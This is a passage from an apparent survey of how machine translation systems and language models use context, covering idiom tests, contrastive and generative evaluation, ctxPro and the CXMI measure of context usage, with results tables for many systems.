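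GPT-4 also had to make the intended reading unmistakable within a single sentence, so the clues are usually stronger and closer to the idiom than in ordinary text. One example of literal use in its instructions has people holding steel ice hammers as they *broke the ice*. In a novel, the reader may have to remember from a page earlier that the characters are on a frozen lake. GPT-4's sentences may also be easier for ChatGPT to translate than a newspaper's, because both models come from the same company.

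*Killing Two Flies with One Stone* (Ármannsson, Hafsteinsson and colleagues, 2024) tested English-to-Icelandic translation with 397 sentences that use an idiom figuratively and 201 that use the same kind of phrase literally. Most of the sentences came from news text rather than from a model. The idioms were chosen because they have no direct Icelandic equivalent, so a word-for-word translation would not also convey the figurative meaning.

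A program scored each translation against lists of acceptable and unacceptable words. For example, the Icelandic word for the color pink is an error when *in the pink* refers to good health but required when it describes a boxer's clothes. The researchers then checked roughly 100 figurative and 50 literal translations per system by hand. The table gives the hand-checked accuracies for some of the 17 systems.

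| System (2024) | Figurative sentences | Literal sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 75% | 86% |
| Unbabel-Tower70B | 63% | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 43% | 83% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 27% | 62% |
| ONLINE-B | 23% | 90% |
| TranssionMT | 22% | 92% |

The systems in the last two rows seem to default to the literal reading. They had the best or nearly the best results on literal sentences, but so would a system that always translates word for word. Claude 3.5 scored a few points lower on literal sentences but got more than three times as many figurative ones right. GPT-4 did much worse than Claude 3.5, so using a large language model was not enough to remove the literal default, at least for a language as small as Icelandic.

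The opposite error, translating a literal phrase as an idiom, inspired the test. The Icelandic equivalent of "kill two birds with one stone" is "kill two flies with one blow", and a prominent online service translated the idiom correctly. But it also turned the birds into flies when translating *He killed two birds yesterday*. Four of the tested systems made the same mistake. A system can evidently default to the literal reading of most idioms but to the figurative reading of one that is common enough in its training data.

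### Newer translation tests use only figurative sentences

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested newer models on idiom translation, but only with idioms used figuratively. A system that always chose the figurative reading would never misread an idiom in these tests, so they can detect only a default to the literal reading.

With that restriction, systems still default to translating idioms literally. *G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues) tested a range of language models on matching idioms across languages and generating equivalents, and found that a bias towards literal translation was a dominant cause of failure, especially into languages with little text. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (2025) sorted errors into seven types and found that literal and partial translations were among the most common, so the problem isn't confined to English idioms.

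*Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (Liu, Ghosh and Jiang, 2025) compared translations of English sentences with and without verbal idioms, such as *spill the beans*. Eight systems, including Google Translate and three language models, translated the sentences into seven languages. Automatic scores were lower for the sentences with idioms. One scorer, xCOMET, also marks the words it classifies as errors, and its marks overlapped the idiom in 53 percent of Google Translate's sentences and 79 percent of Opus MT's.

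Automatic scores need caution because the scorers can also favor literal translations. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, paired English sentences with a literal and an idiomatic translation in nine languages. For *That name doesn't ring a bell*, the Spanish candidates were the literal *no toca una campana* and the idiomatic *no me suena*. They had 11 dedicated scorers and 10 language models rate both kinds of translation without human references, then divided each one's average score for the literal translations by its average for the idiomatic ones. A ratio above 1 means that the scorer rated the incorrect literal translations higher on average.

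Of the automatic scorers tested, only the two larger versions of Google's MetricX-24 and the language model Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) consistently preferred the idiomatic translations. xCOMET did not, so some of the idiom translations it marked as errors in the 2025 study may have been good. Liu and colleagues also looked at human ratings of the best systems in the WMT contests from 2017 to 2024. These ratings were lower for sentences with idioms too, though less consistently, while ratings of human translations hardly dropped. Idioms do lower the quality of machine translation, but automatic scores are a poor measure of how much. The BLEURT comparison in TIDE should be less affected because BLEURT compares each translation with a human one, which is figurative when the idiom is.

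### Adopting a wrong hint

One remedy for literal translation is to look up the idiom and put its meaning in the prompt. In *Exposing the Cracks*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the lookup goes wrong. The context in their experiment is a definition rather than the surrounding text, but the experiment separates sensitivity to context from correct use of it more cleanly than most.

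Three Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4 translated 200 sentences containing idioms in each of ten translation directions. In different runs, the models received the idiom's correct meaning, a word-for-word translation, an irrelevant variant of that translation, or the opposite meaning. For the Finnish *kankkulan kaivoon*, these were "down the drain", "to Kankkula's well", the same phrase with a house instead of a well, and "to good use".

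They then computed two scores. Fidelity is another model's rating, from 0 to 3, of how well the translation conveys the idiom's true meaning. The context adoption rate, which measures a form of context sensitivity, is the share of sentences in which the supplied meaning appears in the translation made with the hint but not in the one made without it.

Models translated idioms best when the hint gave the correct meaning. When the hint was wrong, they still often adopted it, and their translations became less faithful the further the hint was from the true meaning. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3 didn't help, and the model tended to find justifications for the wrong hint. Training models to resist bad hints made them worse at using good ones.

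Following a hint isn't unreasonable in itself, since a human translator would normally trust a client's explanation of a phrase. But most translators would object to an explanation that contradicted the sentence. The finding also limits what a high sensitivity score can show, because a model may change its translation in response to a clue without testing whether the clue fits.

### Language models that lean towards the figurative reading

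None of these newer studies has a model translate the same phrase in both readings, as TIDE and the Icelandic test did. The recent tests that do include both readings have models state what a phrase means, so they measure comprehension, which translation depends on but doesn't fully reveal.

*Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) tests whether models can tell literal from figurative uses of 402 idioms in 2,066 English sentences, split evenly between the two uses. Each idiom keeps the same form in its literal and figurative sentences, because a change such as *the tin bucket* would reveal the literal reading. The strictest score counts an idiom as correct only if the model labels all of its sentences correctly. GPT-4o scored 49 percent by this measure, although 84 percent of its individual answers were right.

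The lower figure doesn't mean that GPT-4o has a fixed reading for half the idioms. There are about five sentences per idiom, and if its errors were random, it would get all five right only 42 percent of the time (0.84⁵). It also did about equally well on both readings, labelling every figurative sentence correctly for 69 percent of idioms and every literal one for 71 percent. Older models leaned heavily towards the figurative reading. For Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), the shares were 93 and 25 percent, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in TIDE, they were 83 and 44 percent.

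Some 2025 models show the same tendency on a harder test. For *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of 18 languages and dialects collected 2,278 idioms and wrote sentences for them. About 80 percent of the idioms also have a literal use. The test gives a model an idiom in a sentence or a short dialogue, and the model chooses among the idiom's figurative meaning, its literal meaning and two wrong answers.

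The researchers also asked for each idiom's meaning without context, offering only its two real meanings, literal and figurative. The first column of numbers below is the share of figurative choices minus the share of literal ones, in percentage points. The other columns give accuracy with context, in percent. The high-resource languages are Chinese, Japanese and Russian, and the low-resource group has 12 languages and dialects, including Yoruba, Tamil and Egyptian Arabic.

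| Model | Figurative lean without context | High-resource, figurative | High-resource, literal | Low-resource, figurative | Low-resource, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +79.4 | 98.6 | 40.2 | 94.8 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | +54.9 | 97.0 | 35.2 | 86.7 | 58.9 |
| Mixtral | −2.1 | 79.4 | 67.0 | 35.7 | 60.1 |

A lean of +79.4 means Gemini chose the figurative meaning about nine times in ten, and a literal context often failed to override that default. Mixtral, an older and weaker model with almost no default, did best of the nine models on literal uses. But the strength of the lean doesn't fully explain accuracy on literal uses, since GPT-5.2 leaned less than Gemini and still did worse on them in the high-resource languages.

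The test itself may cause some of the literal errors. Almheiri and colleagues wrote the answer options to fit the dialogues, and the literal option sometimes fits the matching sentence poorly, especially in Japanese. The question "What does the phrase mean?" also encourages a dictionary definition. But native speakers averaged 94 percent on a sample of the same questions from nine languages. In Russian, they scored 99 percent, while the better of the two proprietary models scored 65.

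These results seem to contradict the translation studies, in which the typical error is an overly literal translation. Part of the explanation is that those studies contain few or no literal uses, so they can't detect a default to the figurative reading. The tasks also differ, because a model can translate a literal sentence correctly word for word without settling which reading is meant, whereas a multiple-choice question requires it to choose. With a figurative sentence, a model may interpret the idiom correctly but still not produce a natural translation. That would explain why Claude 3.5 did better on literal sentences than on figurative ones in Icelandic, the reverse of the pattern in comprehension.

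A test that asks only about figurative meanings gives little evidence of how a model chooses between literal and figurative readings, even when the test varies the context. In *Memorization or Reasoning* (2025), adding an example sentence raised Qwen 2.5's accuracy on Turkish idioms from 37 to 69 percent. Every question asked for the idiomatic meaning, so the sentence helped the model guess what an unfamiliar idiom meant, not decide whether the phrase was being used as an idiom.

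An experiment on the internals of small language models suggests why the figurative reading can dominate without excluding the literal one. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025), Oh, Huang and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen models unfinished English sentences such as *He would kick the bucket because he was so*. Words like *old* or *sick* continue the figurative reading, and words like *angry* or *mad* continue the literal one. They then disabled one part of the network at a time, replacing its output on the idiom's words with an average over all the test sentences, and measured how the probabilities of the two sets of words changed.

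Disabling the early layers made figurative continuations less probable and literal ones more probable. Disabling one early layer of Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) lowered the total probability of the figurative words by 0.30 and raised that of the literal words by 0.16. The early layers therefore retrieve the idiom's figurative meaning and suppress the literal one, but the literal meaning still reaches the final prediction by a separate route. When an earlier sentence favored the literal reading, the early layers retrieved the figurative meaning less strongly, and later layers adjusted the reading to fit the surrounding words.

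## Choosing the right translation and producing it

Users of a translation system see only the translation it writes, not how it would rank two candidates. Contrastive accuracy matters to them only if a system that ranks the right translation higher would also produce it. It might not, for two reasons. First, a contrastive test compares only a few of the many possible translations, and a system can give all of those few a tiny probability and write something else. Second, each word's probability depends on the words before it, which usually come from a human translator in a contrastive test but from the system itself in ordinary use.

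### Errors that only the test finds

Vamvas and Sennrich tested contrastive pairs on two kinds of error that machine translation systems hardly ever make, so a reliable test should give any decent system close to 100 percent. For the first, they replaced a noun in a human translation with *Ding* ("thing"), which German speakers use as a vague placeholder. For the second, they put a noun in the genitive after prepositions such as *seit* ("since"), which take the dative in standard German. Some people make this second error when trying to sound correct.

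A 2021 study tested English–German Transformers of two sizes. The large ones had 270 million parameters and learned from 42.9 million sentence pairs. The small ones had 51 million parameters and were trained by distillation, which means they learned from a large system's translations of the training sentences instead of human translations. Machine translations are less varied than human ones, which makes them easier to imitate. The distilled systems scored 35.7 BLEU, not far below the large systems' 37.3.

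The table gives contrastive accuracies in percent for pairs built from human translations and for pairs built from the output of four commercial translation services. The last two rows cover errors that real systems make.

| Error in the wrong candidate | Large, human text | Large, machine text | Distilled, human text | Distilled, machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ding* in place of a noun | 99.1 | 99.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
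| Genitive in place of dative | 95.4 | 99.9 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| Missing *un-*, as in *erwartet* for *unerwartet* ("unexpectedly") | 94.0 | 96.7 | 78.3 | 93.9 |
| Missing clause | 75.5 | 87.7 | 71.3 | 86.3 |

When the pairs come from human text, the distilled systems seem to write *Ding* occasionally and misuse the genitive fairly often. Most of this apparent behavior disappears when the pairs come from machine output.

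One item shows how the false alarm arises. The English sentence says that a committee wanted to vote on an appointment, and the human translator chose *Gremium* and *Personalie* for the two nouns. Both are good German, but a distilled system scored the translation only −3.61. Replacing the improbable *Personalie* with *Ding* raised the score to −2.34, so the item counted as an error. The system's own translation, with *Ausschuss* and *Ernennung*, scored −0.09. Amazon's translation was identical to the system's, and in the pair built from it, the correct version scored −0.09 and the incorrect one −1.25.

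Vamvas and Sennrich measure how far the test sentences are from a system's own output by the distributional discrepancy, which is the average difference between the score of the system's own translation and that of the higher-scoring candidate. For the committee sentence, the difference is −0.09 − (−2.34) = 2.25 with the human pair and zero with the machine pair. Over the whole *Ding* test, the distilled systems averaged 2.5 with human text and 0.7 with machine text.

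The discrepancy can also distort comparisons between systems. When tested on pairs from human text, distillation appears to more than triple the error rate with *un-*, from 6.0 to 21.7 percent, but on pairs from machine text the rate appears to rise from 3.3 to 6.1 percent.

The machine pairs may be somewhat too easy because the researchers kept a machine translation only if it shared the tested word with the human one. This let them check the translations automatically, but it shrank the genitive test from 3,404 items to 635, and they expect unusual cases to drop out more often. They accept this because the pairs are meant to resemble what systems write. They still recommend human text for testing how a system handles wording it would not have produced, which matters when a client prescribes the terms.

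None of these errors depends on other sentences. But DiscEvalMT and ContraPro also use human-written text, so some of the errors on those tests may come from unfamiliar wording rather than a failure to use context.

### Judging what a system wrote by changing the source

A tester can avoid the problem by letting the system translate freely and then judging which reading the translation has. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *Contrastive Conditioning for Assessing Disambiguation in MT*, identify the reading by reversing the contrastive test, keeping the translation fixed and varying the source sentence.

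Suppose a system translates *The doctor asked the nurse to help her with the procedure* into Spanish using *el doctor*, the masculine form. The tester makes two versions of the English sentence, one with "the female doctor" and one with "the male doctor", and a separate translation model computes the probability of the system's Spanish sentence given each. The Spanish sentence will be more probable given "the male doctor". Because *her* shows that the doctor is a woman, the translation counts as an error.

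This method, contrastive conditioning, needs no human translation, no list of acceptable words and no access to the tested system's probabilities, so it can evaluate a commercial service. But it depends on the scoring model responding to the added word, and if the Spanish sentence doesn't reveal the doctor's gender, the two probabilities will differ only by chance.

Vamvas and Sennrich used the method to compare distilled systems with other systems that had similar BLEU scores. They found that the distilled systems overgeneralized more on both ambiguous words and the gender of occupations, using the common reading more often where the context called for the rare one. Unlike the *Ding* errors of distilled systems, which were an artifact of the test, this bias is in the translations themselves.

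A likely cause is that a system outputs the common reading more often than it occurred in the training data, as in the *Schlange* example. The distilled system is trained on that output, which contains "queue" less often than the large system's training data did, so it defaults more strongly to the common reading.

### Searching the output for the right word

Contrastive tests can also err in the other direction, crediting a system with choices it doesn't make when it translates. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt turned four existing contrastive test sets, along with a French version of ContraPro, into generative ones. The system translates the source text, and a program marks the item correct if the output contains the right word and none of the wrong ones. Where the right answer depends on an earlier translation, as in DiscEvalMT, the system has to start its output with that translation and continue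 from there.

They applied both kinds of test to large Transformers that they trained in 2023. Three were context-aware and differed only in the source of their training documents: web pages that exist in two languages, text machine-translated back into English, or both. A fourth condition was a sentence-level system that received several sentences at once, although its training included no such input. The table gives pronoun accuracy in percent.

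| System | German, contrastive | German, generative | French, contrastive | French, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level | 50.0 | 33.2 | 71.6 | 22.5 |
| Sentence-level, given several sentences | 69.0 | 46.3 | 93.1 | 62.3 |
| Context-aware, web documents | 71.6 | 41.9 | 94.3 | 60.4 |
| Context-aware, both kinds | 76.5 | 47.8 | 95.1 | 62.5 |
| Context-aware, back-translated documents | 77.9 | 70.5 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

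The generative scores cover only pronouns whose antecedent is in another sentence, while the contrastive scores also include easier items, so the two columns are not directly comparable. Differences between systems within a column are more informative. In German, the last two systems are 1.4 points apart when they rank given translations and 22.7 points apart when they write their own. In French, the contrastive test ranks these two systems in the wrong order.

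Post and Junczys-Dowmunt see the second row as a warning about contrastive scores, because a system without document training gained 19 points in German and 21 in French. They write that the generative test didn't reflect these gains, but their figures are less clear, since the generative scores also rose, to about the level of two of the context-aware systems. Some of that rise may be due to pronouns from neighboring sentences. This system's output has no markers between sentences, so the researchers had to estimate which part to search.

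The default to *es* explains most of the difference between the last two systems. They were about equally good when the antecedent was in the same sentence. When it was in an earlier sentence, the system trained on both kinds of document got 94 percent of the *es* items right but only 30 percent of *sie* and 21 percent of *er*, while the one trained on back-translated documents got 89, 65 and 59 percent. The system trained on both kinds defaults to *es* when it writes its own translation, even though it often ranks *er* and *sie* correctly in translations it is given.

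To find out why, the researchers supplied the human translation up to the word before the pronoun and let each system continue.

| Context-aware system (German) | Own text throughout | Human text up to the pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| Web documents | 41.9 | 67.5 |
| Both kinds | 47.8 | 72.2 |
| Back-translated documents | 70.5 | 71.1 |

When given the human text, the three systems performed almost equally well, as they had in the contrastive test. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt conclude that the only way to see what a system will do for a user is to let it write the whole translation itself. The experiment shows that the weaker systems' problem lies in the German they write before the pronoun, but doesn't identify what is wrong with it.

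Part of the gain from supplying the human text may not be a real improvement. If a system translates "curtain" as *Gardine* where the human translator wrote *Vorhang*, the right pronoun is *sie*, but only *er* is scored as correct, so a good translation is marked as an error. Supplying the human text removes such cases. They can't explain much of the difference between the systems, though, because the best system hardly gained from the human text and presumably chooses different nouns from the translator about as often as the others do.

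Post and Junczys-Dowmunt acknowledge two flaws in the scoring. It marks a good translation wrong if the translation leaves out the pronoun because it doesn't need it, and it marks a translation correct if the right pronoun appears by chance with a different antecedent. They consider small differences in score insignificant, but their spot checks suggested that the large ones are real. COMET scores for the same subtitles, a separate measure, also support the large differences. The three context-aware systems had COMET scores of 26.0, 27.8 and 32.4 in German, in the order of the table above, and the system trained on back-translated documents also scored highest in French.

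The flaws are worse for tests of other expressions. On ambiguous German words, the systems scored 97 or 98 percent on the contrastive test and 77 or 78 percent on the generative one, with or without document training. On Russian forms of address, the best system chose correctly in 95.0 percent of items but produced the expected word in only 16.9 percent. The expected word is often a verb with a formal or informal ending, such as the Russian for "you smell". A system that uses the right form of a different verb fails the item, so the best system may have used the right form of address in some of the items it failed.

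Pronouns have few synonyms, so the generative score is more trustworthy for them. It can also measure how much context helps. The best German system performed at about chance without any earlier sentences, and its accuracy kept rising until it had seven or eight. It was most accurate when its input also included at least one sentence after the pronoun, which most context-aware systems do not receive.

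### ctxPro: five kinds of context-dependent translation

Wicks and Post (2023), in *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production*, built ctxPro, a larger resource designed from the start for generative testing. Their program uses hand-written rules for each language to find sentences in translated documents that need context. They applied it to film and television subtitles that pair English with German, French, Russian, Polish, Portuguese, Italian and Spanish.

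| Kind | Example | What has to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | *I used to get them, too*, said of migraines | the gender of "them" in Italian |
| Animacy | French *elle se distingue des autres*, said of a rose | "it" or "she" in English |
| Formality | *We'll call you if something happens* | which German "you" to use |
| Auxiliary | *And now you do*, after *you need to know* | the verb that "do" replaces, here French *tu sais* ("you know") |
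| Inflection | *And other athletes*, after *Mostly work with the Knicks* | the case ending of the Russian noun |

For gender, the program looks for an English pronoun, its antecedent and the translations of both, and requires the two translations to agree in gender and number. For auxiliaries, it excludes the usual direct translations, such as French *faire* for "do", because they suggest that nothing is missing from the sentence. Formality has no such check because nothing in a text reliably shows how well two speakers know each other. A system therefore cannot work out the answer to some formality items.

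In 2023, Wicks and Post tested the set on DeepL, then the only commercial provider that advertised translation in context. They ran it both without context and with up to five preceding sentences, and counted an output as correct if it contained the expected word. The last two columns come from *You Are What You Train* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2025), which used ctxPro to test TowerBase, the 7-billion-parameter language model, after training it on subtitles with up to three sentences of context. All figures are percentages. The animacy figures are for translation into English, and inflection doesn't apply to German.

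| Kind | DeepL, German, without context | DeepL, German, with context | DeepL, Russian, without context | DeepL, Russian, with context | TowerBase, German | TowerBase, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 48.1 | 73.3 | 35.9 | 51.8 | 63.6 | 48.3 |
| Animacy | 61.0 | 74.1 | 55.4 | 71.6 | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| Formality | 44.0 | 53.6 | 55.4 | 62.5 | 46.9 | 56.0 |
| Auxiliary | 7.8 | 40.0 | 5.7 | 49.0 | 29.6 | 40.9 |
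| Inflection | – | – | 34.6 | 48.3 | – | 41.9 |

Context improved DeepL's results on every kind of item and in every language tested. The auxiliary items give the clearest evidence, because a system is unlikely to produce the right missing verb by chance. For these items, context cut the share of DeepL's German outputs containing one of the excluded direct translations from about two thirds to about one third. TowerBase scored below DeepL with context throughout, but the two studies used different samples and amounts of context, so the smaller gaps may mean little.

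The German pronouns again show a neuter default. The test has equal numbers of masculine, feminine and neuter items, so Wicks and Post expect a correct system to use a neuter pronoun about a third of the time. DeepL wrote *es* or *ihm* in about two thirds of cases without context and in about 40 percent with it.

The remaining excess may not be a real one, because *ihm* is the dative of both *es* and *er*. The German rules cover nine combinations of gender and case, and *es* or *ihm* is correct in four of them. If the sample is evenly divided among the nine, as Wicks and Post intended, a perfect system would write one of the two words 44 percent of the time. With the same even split, a system that always used the neuter pronoun in the right case would be correct 44 percent of the time, close to DeepL's 48.1 percent without context.

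Automatic selection also lets in bad items. Wicks and Post checked a sample of 100 French gender items and found 92 sound, 3 doubtful and 5 wrong. One used *What is it?* to mean "What's wrong?", where *it* refers to nothing.

They also ran their rules over ContraPro and accepted only 6,003 of its 12,000 items. The rules rejected about a quarter of the *er* and *sie* items but more than three quarters of the *es* items, many of which were sentences with no antecedent, such as *It was your duty*. A system can get such items right by default, so accuracy on *es* in ContraPro, and in the generative test that Post and Junczys-Dowmunt made from it, is poor evidence that a system has found an antecedent. Accuracy on *er* and *sie* is better evidence.

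### Language models that choose and translate

Researchers can also test a large language model by asking it a question about a contrastive pair. Ataee and colleagues did this with 12 models from 2023 to early 2025, and GPT-4o scored 97 percent on the held-out pronoun items of DiscEvalMT.

The study's comparison system, NLLB-200 with 600 million parameters, scored 64 percent on the same items and 54 percent on word choice, where chance is 50. Because NLLB can't answer questions, the researchers gave it the French translation of the first sentence, had it translate the second, and used BERTScore to determine which candidate its translation resembled more. Its 64 percent therefore roughly measures what it produces, while GPT-4o's 97 percent measures what it can recognize when asked.

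The step-by-step prompt did not help most models choose pronouns. Of the five with published held-out results, only GPT-4o improved over the plainest prompt. GPT-4 fell from 94 to 88 percent, GPT-4 Turbo from 91 to 84 and Phi-4 from 90 to 87, while DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion parameters) stayed at 81. The held-out half has only 100 items, each presented twice, so changes of a few points could be due to chance.

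The researchers then had the models translate the second sentence and compared the results with the correct French translation. The prompt included the English of both sentences and the French of the first. These are some of the scores on the pronoun items, without and with instructions to reason. COMET scores range from 0 to 1.

| Model | BLEU, without | BLEU, with | COMET, without | COMET, with |
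|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 | 54 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 53 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 43 | 49 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| NLLB-200 | 37 | – | 0.87 | – |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 34 | 30 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion) | 34 | 33 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 (3.2 billion) | 27 | 23 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Ataee and colleagues found that reasoning helped models that were already good and harmed weaker ones, a pattern they call "wise get wiser." Across the 12 models, the score without reasoning correlated with the gain from reasoning at 0.59 to 0.81 for pronouns, depending on the measure, and at 0.21 to 0.52 for word choice. The pattern had exceptions. Phi-4 gained the most but had a middling score without reasoning, and the COMET scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o barely changed. The DeepSeek models reason without being told to, so the added instructions may have interfered with what they had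 learned to do.

The study doesn't report how many pronouns the models translated correctly, and a BLEU score of 54 is possible with nearly perfect pronouns or with a fair number of errors. Searching the outputs for *le* and *la* would have shown whether GPT-4o also writes the right pronoun 97 percent of the time.

### Free translations by newer models

Scores based on word matching depend on which outputs the program accepts. MT-GenEval, a test of gender in translation, includes items in which only the previous sentence reveals a person's gender. The test's official score counts any output without a word of the wrong gender as correct. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) points out that an empty output therefore scores 100 percent, and the untranslated English text scores 91 to 100 percent, depending on the target language.

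On a stricter score, which also requires a word of the right gender, the systems averaged 47.0 percent when they saw only the sentence and 67.5 percent when they saw the surrounding paragraph. Stating the person's gender in the instructions raised the average to 72.9 percent. If finding the clue to gender were the only difficulty, these instructions should have brought the score close to 100 percent. The translations that still failed must include some that avoid gendered words as well as true errors, and the strict score counts both as failures.

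A system may also produce the right word by default, as Manna and colleagues found with stereotyped occupations, so it helps to change the context and see whether the word changes. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (Wu, Court and Elsner, 2026) did this for Mandarin-to-English translation with GPT-5.5 and eight open models, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. The prompt gave a familiar word a new meaning, for example that 码农 ("programmer") means "apple". The word then appeared in a sentence that suited one of the two meanings, such as one about ripeness or one about employment. A program checked whether the translation contained the English word for the familiar meaning, the one for the new meaning, both or neither. Only about 6 percent of outputs contained both or neither, so word matching was enough to classify nearly all of them.

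The models used the word's new meaning in 86 percent of the sentences that suited it and in 64 percent of those that suited its familiar meaning. When the prompt said that the word "may mean" apple, the figures were 75 and 39 percent. The sentence thus influenced the models' choice more when the definition was tentative, as it would for a careful translator using a doubtful glossary.

In a control without any definition, the models were sensitive to context in a less useful way. They translated the word in its familiar sense 86 percent of the time when the sentence fit that sense, but only 71 percent of the time when the sentence was odd. The familiar sense is still the right translation in an odd sentence, such as one that describes a programmer as ripe.

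Reasoning again affected models differently. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.5 was better at obeying an instruction to ignore the new definition, while two Qwen3 models adopted the definition almost every time.

In these sentences, the clue is close to the word. *Discourse Dependency* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) studies clues that lie far back in a document. Six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, revised draft translations from English into Korean, a language that often omits subjects and marks politeness. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning disabled and received anything from no context to the whole document. The researchers calculated how many sentences back each passage's names and pronouns lead. When the distance was 15 sentences or more, human raters preferred translations that a professional had revised, regardless of how the models received their context,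 but automatic scores showed no difference.

That result fits a failure to use distant context, but it is weaker evidence than a count of wrong pronouns would be. The researchers measured distance to the first mention of a person, even when a later mention was closer. In their example, *him* refers to a John named one sentence earlier, but it gets a distance of four because John first appeared four sentences back. Long distances are also concentrated in fiction, where the average in one of the two benchmarks they analyzed was 53 sentences, compared with 10 in news. Raters may have preferred the professionals' fiction translations partly for their style.

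## Measuring reliance on context directly

Contrastive and generative accuracy can't show whether a system used the context on a given item or its default reading happened to fit. They also cover only the expressions that someone has built a test for. Researchers have therefore tried to observe the influence of context directly. Some compare a system's probabilities with and without context, some alter the context and check whether the translation changes, and others examine the network's internals to see which words it uses.

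### Information gained from context

Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, measure how much more probable a human translation becomes when a system also receives the context. For a test set of *N* sentences, their measure is

CXMI = (1/*N*) × Σ log [P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ) / P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)]

where *x*ᵢ is a source sentence, *y*ᵢ its human translation and *C*ᵢ its context. The abbreviation stands for conditional cross-mutual information. Mutual information is the amount that one thing reveals about another, here the context about the translation. "Conditional" means that the system has the source sentence in both cases, and "cross" means that the probabilities are the system's estimates.

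Suppose a system gives the right pronoun, *sie*, a probability of 0.33 without context and 0.80 with it, and every other word keeps its probability. The probability of the sentence then rises by a factor of 0.80/0.33, or 2.42, and the gain is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.89 nats. Doubling the probability would give a gain of 0.69 nats. If the context misled the system and lowered the probability of *sie* to 0.20, the gain would be −0.50 nats.

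Both probabilities have to come from the same network, because two networks trained separately would also differ for other reasons, such as their random starting values. Fernandes and colleagues therefore varied the number of context sentences during training, so that one network could translate with or without them.

Small Transformers learned to translate from English into German and French using about 200,000 sentences of transcribed talks. Other models first learned from 82 million (German) or 104 million (French) sentence pairs from the web. One set of models received earlier English sentences as context, and another received earlier sentences in the target language.

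The gain rose most when the first sentence of context was added. Further sentences added less and less, and more English context sometimes lowered the gain in the models without web training. The models with web training made better use of target-side context but hardly used the English sentences.

Distant sentences may still matter despite these diminishing returns. The few sentences that need distant context have little effect on an average over a whole test set, and a network may fail to use information that the context contains. When scored on pronouns alone, Post and Junczys-Dowmunt's best German system kept improving until it had seven or eight earlier sentences.

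The size of a gain also doesn't reliably predict whether the output changes. With greedy decoding, raising the right pronoun's probability from 0.05 to 0.20 is a gain of 1.39 nats but changes nothing if *es* stays at 0.70. Raising it from 0.40 to 0.55 is a gain of only 0.32 nats but corrects the output if *es* falls from 0.50 to 0.35. Because gains and losses cancel out in the average, a score of zero could come from a system that ignores context or from one that context helps and hurts equally.

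Fernandes and colleagues checked the measure by correlating the gain on each contrastive item with whether context had turned a wrong choice into a right one. The correlation was 0.37 on ContraPro, with either one or four sentences of context. On DiscEvalMT it was 0.32 for pronouns and 0.21 for word choice.

A correlation of 0.37 means that one variable accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in the other. We shouldn't expect a much higher correlation, because the gain depends only on the probability of the right translation, whereas the contrastive result depends on how that translation ranks against the wrong ones. For example, context that makes both *er* and *sie* twice as probable produces a gain of 0.69 nats without helping the system choose between them.

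### Gains for single words

*When Does Translation Require Context?* applies the same ratio to each word of a translation, given the words before it. The word gains add up to the sentence gain, so in the example above all 0.89 nats come from *sie*.

The researchers trained a small Transformer for each of 14 target languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Turkish, on 113,711 sentences from TED talks. The context was up to three earlier sentences in the target language. They then searched for patterns among the words with the highest gains and found five kinds of expression:

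- pronouns
- forms of address and politeness
- words that should keep the same translation throughout a document
- ellipsis
- verb forms

Earlier tests had not covered verb forms, which can depend on context. Spanish, for example, has several past tenses that could translate *made* in *They made his silly outfits*, a sentence about the people who worked for Louis XIV. The translation uses *hacían*, which describes a habitual activity and matches *tenía* in the sentence before. *Hicieron* would suggest that they made the outfits on one occasion.

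The researchers wrote rules that tag all five kinds of expression in any translated text. Native speakers of eight languages checked a sample and confirmed at least 88 percent of the tags in every category except ellipsis, where the figure ranged from 26 to 78 percent. Overall, tagged words had higher gains than untagged ones.

The tags can then show where a context-aware system improves on a sentence-level one. Small context-aware systems often did better on ellipsis and forms of address, but not on repeated words or verb forms. Larger models trained on web data also improved on repeated words and pronouns, particularly when given a human translation as context.

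A word's gain measures how much context helped one network, which may differ from how much the word needs context. If a small Transformer can't use the clue to a missing verb, the verb's gain will be near zero, even if a human translator would need the clue. The method can reveal kinds of ambiguity that nobody thought to test, but it is likely to miss those the network handles worst.

### Improvements that don't come from the context

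Comparing separately trained systems can badly overstate how much context helps. Kim, Tran and Ney (2019), in *When and Why is Document-level Context Useful in Neural Machine Translation?*, trained sentence-level Transformers and context-aware versions that also received the previous English sentence. They selected the test sentences where the context-aware output needed less editing to match the human translation. A native-level speaker of each target language then judged why each one improved, using the texts and the network's attention to the context.

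| Reason for the improvement | English–Italian | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to something mentioned earlier | 21 | 2 |
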